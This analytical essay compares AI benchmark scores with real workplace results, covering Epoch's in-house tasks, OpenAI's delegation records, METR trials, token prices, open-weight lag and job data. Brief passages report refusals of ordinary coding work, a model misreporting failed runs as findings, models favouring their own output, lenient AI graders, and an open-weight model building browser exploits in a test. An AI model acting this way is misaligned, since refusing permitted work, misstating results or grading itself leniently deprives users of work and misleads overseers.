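Even a well-controlled comparison of two models covers only the tasks in the benchmark. An organisation can instead give AI some of its own work and mark the results as if an employee had submitted them. It can also look at the tasks its staff already give to AI and count how many the AI finishes. Several organisations published results of one kind or the other in 2026. Nearly all of them build or study AI, so the results cover research and software much better than work such as sales or payroll.

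### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI agents to do his job. The agents failed every task he gave them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* explains the idea of choosing real work tasks and regularly checking how much AI has improved at them.

Epoch then expanded the experiment into the Epoch Automation Reports, which cover tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch marks the work manually against a rubric, and a score of 100% means it would be fine to hand the task over to AI.

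Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were the two models that met 65% of the requirements in October without passing any task. Models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that calls for judgment. Hong and colleagues describe a graphic that Fable 5.1 designed after seeing many examples of Epoch's style. It was so crammed with information that it communicated very little, while Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple chart.

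The 65% average leaves out the basic chart-making task that Epoch had removed. It covers five kinds of task, so counting chart-making as a sixth, with a score of 100%, would raise it to about 71%. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI has mastered them, the average could stay near 65% for years while staff do less and less of the work themselves.

When Hong tested newer models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, the leading pair had been two points apart on the index and level on Epoch's own tasks. The November result is further evidence that a general index is a poor guide to the differences between leading models. However, the 17-point gap comes from a few kinds of task at one research group, and another employer might find a smaller gap or the opposite ranking.

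No model met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task in November, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

### Why 65% of a rubric can mean redoing the work

A model that meets 65% of the items in a rubric may have done less than 65% of the work if the items it met were the easy ones. In Epoch's tests, for example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

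An early mistake can also spoil the work that follows. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Suppose such an experiment takes a person one hour to set up, one hour to run, and six hours to analyse and write up. Correcting the limit takes a minute, but the analysis and write-up used bad data, so up to seven of the eight hours' work, including the run, has to be done again. The faulty report could still meet most of the items in a rubric if its arithmetic is correct, its charts are clear and its structure is sensible.

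The reviewer does not know which 35% is missing, so has to check everything. Models may not help much with the checking, since in November they preferred their own output to better work by people.

Work that fails can still save time. The formula in the earlier $420 example assumed that a professional throws away any work that doesn't pass. Suppose the professional repairs the model's draft instead, and this saves a share *s* of the usual time. Trying the model first then saves money if

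*s* × *w* > *m* + *c*,

where *w* is the cost of doing the task by hand, *m* the model's fee and *c* the cost of checking. With a fee of $5 and two hours of checking at $60 an hour, the draft has to save more than 30% of the professional's time. A good analysis with a cluttered chart might manage that, but the flawed experiment probably would not. Both could have the same rubric score.

A model that meets 82% of a task's requirements can still be far from passing. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 95% per requirement, this rises to 60%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a model could fail nearly every task for a long time and then start passing many of them after a fairly small improvement. Hong and colleagues expect the economic impact of AI to grow in this way, as AI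 reaches the passing threshold on one task after another.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

Software has a similar gap between passing a test and doing acceptable work. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Suppose an AI model writes 100 fixes, 80 pass the tests, and half of those are good enough. The tests have removed 20 bad fixes, but a maintainer still has to read 80 to find the 40 worth accepting.

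Version 2.0 of FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-tools company Cognition, was released on 27 October 2026. It grades a model's changes to a program on whether the project's maintainer would merge them, which means adding them to the main version. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1%.

Models do far better when code only has to pass tests. Claude Opus 5, an older model, scored 99.4% on the repaired tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Some of the 50-point difference may come from the two benchmarks using different tasks, but METR found a large gap on the same set of fixes, which suggests that the stricter standard explains much of it.

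The 49.1% also cannot be compared with GPT-6 Astra's 53.3% on FrontierCode 1.1, because the test changed.

### The tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate

Epoch and Cognition chose the tasks for their tests. Records of use have the advantage of covering tasks that somebody wanted done anyway. The most detailed published records come from OpenAI, whose researchers use coding agents throughout the day. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) on 18 November.

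The second report estimates how often agents finished a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated time for a person | Finished unaided, March | Finished unaided, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing serving code, which runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users.

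#### How OpenAI estimates success and length

The times in the table are OpenAI's estimates, so some tasks will be in the wrong band.

In the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify tasks as successes or failures, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The November comparison uses an updated method.

Leaving out uncertain cases can raise the reported success rate. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, and the outcome is clear for 70 of them, including 32 successes. The published rate is 32 out of 70, or 46%. If only 6 of the other 30 tasks succeeded, the true rate is 38%. This could happen if researchers often abandon a failing task without recording that it failed.

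The Center for AI Safety's AI judge of freelance projects was too lenient, especially with newer agents, and OpenAI's classifier may be too. If it similarly overrates more polished work, the true increase since March is smaller than the one in the table.

Requiring agents to finish unaided has the opposite effect, because it excludes many useful results. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs one correction halfway through a six-hour task may still save its user most of the day.

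#### How changing habits affect the trend

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% cannot be attributed to better models alone. The invented figures below show how large this effect could be. In the first example, the agent stays the same but researchers learn which tasks suit it. In the second, the agent improves a lot but researchers respond by giving it harder work.

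| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Easy tasks as a share of the total | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example, March | 60% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| First example, October | 60% | 15% | 69% | 46% |
| Second example, March | 60% | 15% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Second example, October | 80% | 30% | 15% | 37.5% |

Grouping the tasks by length does not solve this problem. Watching a training run for three hours and writing three hours' worth of serving code are in the same length band, but agents are much better at watching the training run.

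There is some evidence for shifts in both directions. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by kind of work, using the categories from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a list of more than 60 AI research tasks. Between January and August, agents' work on monitoring runs and technical help grew notably. Since agents are good at monitoring, more of it should raise the overall success rate. But researchers also delegated longer and higher-level tasks more often, which should lower it.

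People outside OpenAI have started asking AI to do longer tasks too. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. The task lengths are again estimates, and all the researchers work for OpenAI or did the study as its paid contractors.

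OpenAI could separate the two effects by running a March agent and an October agent on the same sample of tasks, with the same files and code. That would be expensive, and some tasks would be hard to recreate. Without such a comparison, the records show only that researchers now get many more unaided results from the tasks they choose to delegate. Better models are probably part of the reason, given their progress on fixed tests, but the records can't show how large a part.

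#### Spending, activity and what researchers say

In October, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, it was worth $23,000. The true cost to OpenAI may be much lower, and the rise could partly come from a switch to more expensive models. Still, $2,400 a day is $300 an hour over an eight-hour day. The model's fee was so small in the GDPval calculations that it hardly mattered, but that is no longer a safe assumption for heavy users of agents.

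According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. This measures activity, so hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as hours spent solving a problem. OpenAI's researchers also now run more experiments, but they have more computing power, which would probably have increased the number anyway.

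Some of the more convincing evidence is a fall in researchers' requests for help from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI does not know of any other human-run channel where people asked these questions instead. Researchers seem to be getting acceptable help from agents with this part of their work.

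Agents are much less useful for deciding what to work on. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of their output in the September report. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

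OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. The question was hypothetical.

Anthropic publishes a measure that comes closer to the share of work done by AI. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by how long they would take people. However, it relies partly on ratings by Claude, and supervising the work still takes some of a person's time. The 26% cannot be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is the success rate on tasks that researchers delegated.

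### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

The writer Ramez Naam has used OpenAI's records to check the time horizons that METR derives from its tests. He has also used similar data that Google published in its documentation for the Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam compares horizons at 80% success.

Naam converts models' benchmark scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons. For matched models, these are 33 times as long as the horizons in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario, an influential forecast of very rapid AI progress, gives ratios of 111 and 114.

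Naam also estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes. A researcher who wants an agent to succeed unaided 80% of the time could give it only tasks that take a person around ten minutes.

The OpenAI figure can be roughly checked against the percentages for March and October by fitting METR's curve to the two bands, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints). In October, the odds of success were 0.85 in the shorter band and 0.54 in the longer one, which gives a slope of 0.66 and a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon is then 2.2 × (1/4)^(1/0.66) hours, or about 16 minutes.

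| | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1.0 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 0.66 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. This fits Naam's finding that the internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than in the forecasts. But the shorter band starts at two hours, so a figure of 16 minutes requires extending the curve well beyond the data. Rounding in the published percentages alone could put the October figure anywhere from 12 to 21 minutes and the March figure from 9 to 17.

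The choice of 80% also makes the gap look wider, but the gap is still very large at 50%. At that success rate, the best models have a METR horizon of roughly a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, that is about 18 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's records.

#### Three objections

Naam's essay lists three objections from critics: Epoch's index might not be the right measure, Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, and some tasks that staff delegate might be impossible.

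Converting index scores into hours is imprecise, but the time horizon doubles about every 5 index points, so an index error would have to be about 25 points to create a 33-fold gap by itself. At the recent pace, 25 points is almost two years of progress. A gap also appears in a comparison that does not use the index. METR's tests gave Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, an 80% horizon of about one hour, five times the 12 minutes from OpenAI's records in the autumn, when researchers had better models.

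A large lead for Anthropic would matter more for the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best models from any company. It would not explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam matched the models for those. Such a lead could mean that agents do much better inside Anthropic than inside OpenAI. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published records as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls on it to do so.

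Impossible tasks could explain more of the gap. Researchers try ideas that may not work, and may ask for things that the available data or software can't support. If one delegated task in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Leaving those tasks out would raise the October success rates from 46% and 35% to about 58% and 44%. The same calculation would then give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 16, which would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about 12-fold.

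Errors in the estimated times have a similar effect. They put some long tasks in the short band and some short tasks in the long one, which makes success rates in the two bands look more alike, so the curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon shorter. However, researchers probably avoid giving agents tasks they expect the agents to fail, which makes the agents look more reliable than they would be on all of the researchers' work.

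Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks' bias towards clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, a bias METR is already trying to reduce. This explanation is plausible, and none of the objections seems large enough to remove the gap. The exact ratio is much less certain, and a more careful analysis of the same records could probably change it by a factor of two or three.

### Timing people with and without AI

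An agent's success rate does not show how much faster its user works. METR tried to measure that in a 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI. Yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to be careful with surveys like OpenAI's.

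People still cite the 19% figure, but it comes from a study of tools that are long out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes a follow-up in which more recent models did speed developers up. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

One problem is that some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work faster. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand, and AI would cut five of them to one hour and the other five to 3.6 hours. The measured time saving would be about 43% if the developer submitted all ten tasks, but only 10% if the developer kept back the five that AI helps with most.

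Another problem is that timing each task separately understates the speed-up from AI when developers run several agents at once. Suppose a developer using AI works on three tasks in parallel, each of which would take two hours by hand, and finishes them all after three hours. The developer has done six hours' worth of work in three, but a timer on each task shows three hours instead of two, so AI appears to have made each task take 50% longer. Running several agents is now common, at least among heavy users. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers have average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, and Johnston and colleagues found that over 10% of Codex users run three or more at once at some point each week.

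METR has been looking for other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. On 30 November it published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot of a new kind of trial. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning (further training) an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

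With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because there was only one task, participants could not hold back tasks that suited AI. They also never had to work without AI, which removes one reason for refusing to take part. Counting only participants' hours of active work, and not the time an agent works alone, avoids some of the confusion that parallel agents cause.

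The gain from one model to the next was smaller here than on the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5 completed almost four times as many projects as Opus 4.6. The comparison is loose because the work was very different and Fable 5 had a better setup on the index. There is also no reason to expect the two ratios to match, because a person can rescue a weaker model's failed attempt and can slow down a stronger model by taking time to think or check its output.

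A script's running time is easy to measure, so the pilot has the same bias towards clear-cut tasks that Naam criticises in benchmarks. It also has no group working without AI, so although it can show that Fable 5 is more helpful than Opus 4.6 on this task, it can't show how much time either model saves compared with working by hand.

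## What prices, competition and employment show

A trial can show that a model speeds up a piece of work. For the work to be a commodity, several suppliers must also be able to provide it, and its price must be close to the cost of production. Evidence on these two conditions comes from price lists, comparisons between suppliers, and statistics on hiring and output.

### The falling price of a fixed score

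AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They usually charge more for output, the text a model writes, than for input, the text it reads.

To measure how fast AI is getting cheaper, researchers pick a benchmark score and track the lowest price at which any model can reach it. Epoch AI did this in March 2025 and found that token prices had fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Later that year, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT counted the whole cost of running each benchmark, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses, and found that the cost of a given score had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. Altman's thousandfold reduction in 16 months is about 180-fold a year, which is possible for some tasks but far from typical.

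The fall has continued in 2026. In July, Claude's top model, Claude Fable 5, which was released in June, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to a developer's blog post, *The Kimi K3 Moment* (Bochinski, 2026). In October, the Chinese company Moonshot AI began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro for $2 and $10 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Kimi scores higher than Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, so the token price of Fable 5's level of performance fell by 80% in less than five months. This comparison assumes that the two models use about as many tokens for the same job. Bochinski found nearly identical token counts for Claude and an earlier Kimi model, but only on one person's coding work.

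The highest scores still cost much more. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6.1 Sol by three points and cost almost eight times as much per task. A buyer who doesn't need those three points can save nearly $9 a task by choosing GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Cheaper tokens and dearer tasks

The price of a finished task can rise while the price of a token falls, because newer models often reason for longer and work through more steps. In this invented example, a buyer runs a model repeatedly until a checker accepts the result, and each attempt has the same chance of success:

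| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $20 | $4 |
| Tokens per attempt | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Model's fee per attempt | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Chance of an acceptable result | 50% | 80% |
| Average attempts needed | 2 | 1.25 |
| Model's fees per finished task | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| Checking, at $30 per attempt | $60.00 | $37.50 |
| Total per finished task | $64.00 | $42.50 |

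The token price drops by 80%, but the model's fees for a finished task rise by 25%. The buyer still saves a third overall because the newer model fails less often, so its work needs less checking. The saving also depends on the cheaper tokens, since at the old token price the newer model's fees would be $25.00 and the total $62.50. Even at the new price, using 10 million tokens per attempt would raise the newer model's total to $87.50 and eliminate the saving.

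AI use within OpenAI has grown quickly. OpenAI reported in September that its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August 2026. By October the figure was $2,400, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. That is two doublings in roughly two months, in line with the monthly doubling that Emberson estimated for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. According to OpenAI, median use of Codex also grew 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department between November 2025 and June 2026.

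These figures show that a company's AI bill can rise steeply while token prices fall. The cost of each finished task hasn't necessarily risen, since employees may be finishing many more of them.

Token prices may also be a poor guide to the cost of production. Bochinski writes that Anthropic withdrew Fable from its $20-a-month plan and infers that the company couldn't afford to offer it at that price. If some sellers are losing money on heavy users, today's prices could be below cost. Some costs are also rising. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Federal Reserve's blog, reports that demand from AI companies has raised the price of memory chips enough to affect consumer electronics.

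### How far open-weight models trail

The leading laboratories have stayed close on general indices, though a single release can open a temporary gap. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in that month's *Epoch Brief*. That was eight points above the October score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but by mid-November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly level with Fable 5.2.

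Open-weight models are especially important in keeping prices down because any company with enough computers can download one and sell access to it. The model's developer therefore can't charge much more than the cost of running it. The developer of a closed model can charge more only if its model is better, more convenient or more trusted.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model to match its Progress Index score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because Claude Fable 5.1 had matched its score on 1 September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

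Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag has since grown to 93 days, and it will grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Raschka's earlier figures, all measured at release, range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 175 for Ergo. He points out that the closed laboratories may have had equally good models in private before their release dates.

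Other estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier vary with the tests used. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a longer lag on those with private questions. For cybersecurity, the UK government's AI Security Institute published an estimate in July in *AISI's How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI and Barry published another in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

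| Source | Kind of test | Lag of leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more to public tests. The evidence is thin, with only about 110 scores, but the gap on the Artificial Analysis index also widened after version 5 gave private tests more weight. On that version, Kimi scored about nine points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol at the same token prices, so the open-weight model was not clearly better value.

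A model that trails the leading models by six months can still be good enough. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A buyer whose needs don't change can simply wait until an open-weight model meets them.

### Why equal scores do not make models interchangeable

Wheat is a commodity because a miller can replace one farm's grain with another's of the same grade. Two models with the same score may not be interchangeable in this way. Suppose each scores 80% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. The choice between them affects the outcome of 40 tasks if they have no failures in common, but none if they fail on the same 20.

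Models also differ in which tasks they refuse and how much customers can use them. Bochinski could not tell Kimi K3 and Claude apart on ordinary coding but still saw them as different products, because Claude refused whole categories of work and its subscriptions had much tighter limits. This is one developer's experience, and a bank might instead pay extra for a supplier with strict safeguards and a contract under its own country's law.

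The newest abilities also keep their price longer than older ones. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, a task gets much cheaper once an open-weight model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which people are willing to pay for. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will win a growing share of repetitive automation in particular.

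SemiAnalysis's comparison of open and closed models on the tests of each period supports this account. On the early tests, Llama 2 scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7, with the period's best result set at 100. By December 2024 the open-weight DeepSeek V3, at 94.1, had nearly caught up with GPT-4o, at 95.5, but laboratories were already moving on to harder tests and longer tasks. Open-weight models can therefore repeatedly turn older abilities into a commodity without ending the market for the newest ones.

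### Professional fees and selling prices

If AI had turned office work into a commodity, clients would be paying less for it. Direct evidence on fees is scarce. A 2023 study by Xiang Hui and colleagues looked at Upwork, the marketplace that supplied most of the Remote Labor Index's projects. It found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most affected occupations got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. Earnings fell by more than the number of jobs, so clients may have been paying less per job or ordering smaller jobs. The models available then were far weaker than today's.

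The Banque de France, the French central bank, surveyed about 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees between February and April (Genre and Parpais, 2026, *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises*). Two-thirds used generative AI, and 31% of those, or about 21% of all the firms, had already seen a productivity gain. Over the next three years, firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment, but no significant fall in their selling prices.

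That is what one would expect if firms plan to keep most of the savings. Competition could still force them to cut prices later, especially if their rivals save as much. The survey also covers only about half of the French economy and records managers' opinions, which may be no more accurate than those of the developers who believed AI had made them faster.

### Young workers and hiring

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records for millions of workers up to June 2026. As Brookings explains, studies of this kind score each occupation's exposure to AI by how much of its work AI could do or how often people use AI for it, then compare employment in more and less exposed occupations.

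Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

A 19% gap measures young workers' employment in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, not the share of jobs lost. Suppose each group started with 100,000 young workers. If the less exposed group grew to 110,000, a 19% gap would leave the exposed group at about 89,000. If the less exposed group grew to 125,000, the same gap would leave the exposed group at about 101,000, slightly more than it started with.

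Factors other than AI could also have caused part of the gap. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young people in the US and the UK starting in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. By then, interest rates were rising, and many technology companies had begun to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

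The difference between age groups is some evidence that AI caused the fall in employment. Employment of younger customer service representatives, for example, fell while that of older ones stayed fairly stable. However, any hiring freeze hurts young people first, because they are looking for a first job. To identify AI as the cause, researchers need to compare employers that face the same business conditions but use different amounts of AI.

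#### France and Canada

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compares both occupations and firms. Since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations whose tasks AI can most easily do or assist. But firms that report using AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment.

The two findings are compatible because fewer people are also leaving their jobs. If a firm with 1,000 employees normally hires 100 people a year and loses 100, and both numbers drop to 80, its headcount stays at 1,000 even though it has hired 20 fewer applicants.

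The French study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs and notes that the jobs easiest to do from home are also the easiest to automate. This overlap makes the cause harder to identify, because hiring would fall in many of the same occupations even without AI if employers became less willing to train beginners remotely.

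A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, Head Topics reported in November 2026. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a more general cause. The result doesn't rule out a smaller effect on exposed jobs, because a general slump can hide one.

### Output and productivity

AI has already raised US economic output, but mostly because companies are spending money on it. In November, the economist Jason Furman estimated the size of this increase (Furman 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*). He used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to simulate output without the rise in data-centre investment.

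By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that 75% of it went on imports, mainly computers, which add nothing to American GDP. He estimates that the construction boom alone raised GDP by about 0.3%. The rise in share prices that came with it, which makes people richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%. Together they also lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

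None of that 0.6% comes from AI doing people's work, because the simulation deliberately leaves out productivity gains. Furman describes the signs of such gains as "debatable and not large". The data centres' effect on demand does not depend on how well the AI models in them score on benchmarks. Furman also cautions that his figures come from a single economic model and depend on assumptions such as the import share.

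Economists disagree about whether the productivity gains from AI have begun. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports the argument that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies began to benefit from earlier investment in AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the recent increase probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They find only small effects on productivity so far, and small and mixed effects on the labour market.

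### Why scores have outrun economic effects

Timing explains part of the gap. The American payroll data end in June 2026, and Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis that month. The best published score on the Remote Labor Index was then about 4%, and it didn't reach 41.3% until November. No employment study could yet have detected the effects of the models behind that increase. But timing can't explain the whole gap, because models were already winning or tying most comparisons on GDPval by the end of 2025.

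#### Slow adoption

Firms may need more time. Carollo and colleagues report that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that most French firms that use it do so in a limited or experimental way. Reorganising a business around a new technology can also take more work than installing it. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that factories built around one central engine, with belts driving all the machines, had to be redesigned before they could get the full benefit of electric power. Costs may even rise during such a transition.

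OpenAI is a useful test of whether slow adoption explains the gap, because its researchers are among the heaviest users of AI. Without help, its agents still finish fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them. Faster adoption elsewhere would therefore not remove the gap, although AI research is harder to automate than much office work.

#### Missing parts of jobs and the cost of checking

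Benchmarks may cover too little of what people do at work. An AI that did all of the account manager's desk tasks would still leave the manager with more than half of the working week to fill. In the French survey, 38% of firms named a lack of uses as the main obstacle to doing more with AI. Some of those firms may not have looked hard enough for uses, but others may have little work that resembles a benchmark task.

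Checking AI output can also take up much of the time that AI saves. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. Mathematicians can often use software to check a proof, as OpenAI did for many of these results. A manager who receives a market analysis has no such software and may have to redo much of the reasoning.

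#### Easily marked tasks

The remaining explanation, from Naam, is that benchmark scores exaggerate what AI can do. If benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark, scores can rise quickly while performance on ordinary work improves much more slowly.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

All four explanations predict small economic effects today, but they differ in what should happen to firms that already use AI heavily:

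| Explanation | What heavy users should experience |
|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Large gains, which grow as the firm reorganises |
| Missing parts of jobs | Much less time on some tasks, but little change in the rest of the week |
| Cost of checking | Faster drafts, with much of the saved time going into review |
| Easily marked tasks | Much lower success on the firm's own work than on benchmarks |

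The French finding that heavy users of AI employ about as many people as other firms is consistent with both small and large productivity gains. A firm with large gains might use them to win more customers and keep all its staff.

A better study would give AI tools to randomly chosen teams in the same company and follow them for a year or more. The teams would record the hours they spent on drafting, checking and other work, and how much output their customers accepted. Choosing teams at random would avoid the bias that arises when enthusiastic or well-run teams adopt AI first. A long trial would show whether the gains grow as people reorganise their work, which an eight-hour experiment cannot show.

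Researchers could test whether benchmarks favour easy tasks by taking a random sample of everything an office did in a month, including work nobody would think of giving to an AI. A model would attempt each task with access to the same files and colleagues as the office's workers, and the person who requested the work would decide whether to accept the result. If the acceptance rate were close to the model's benchmark score, the choice of benchmark tasks could not explain much of the gap.

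Testing the claim about commodities also requires data on fees. Invoices for a standard job, such as translating a contract or drawing a floor plan, would show whether its price is approaching the cost of running a model and checking the result. Researchers would also have to track quality and the number of orders, because fees can fall when demand is weak or clients settle for worse work. A falling price with steady quality, rising orders and several independent suppliers would be strong evidence that the job had become a commodity.
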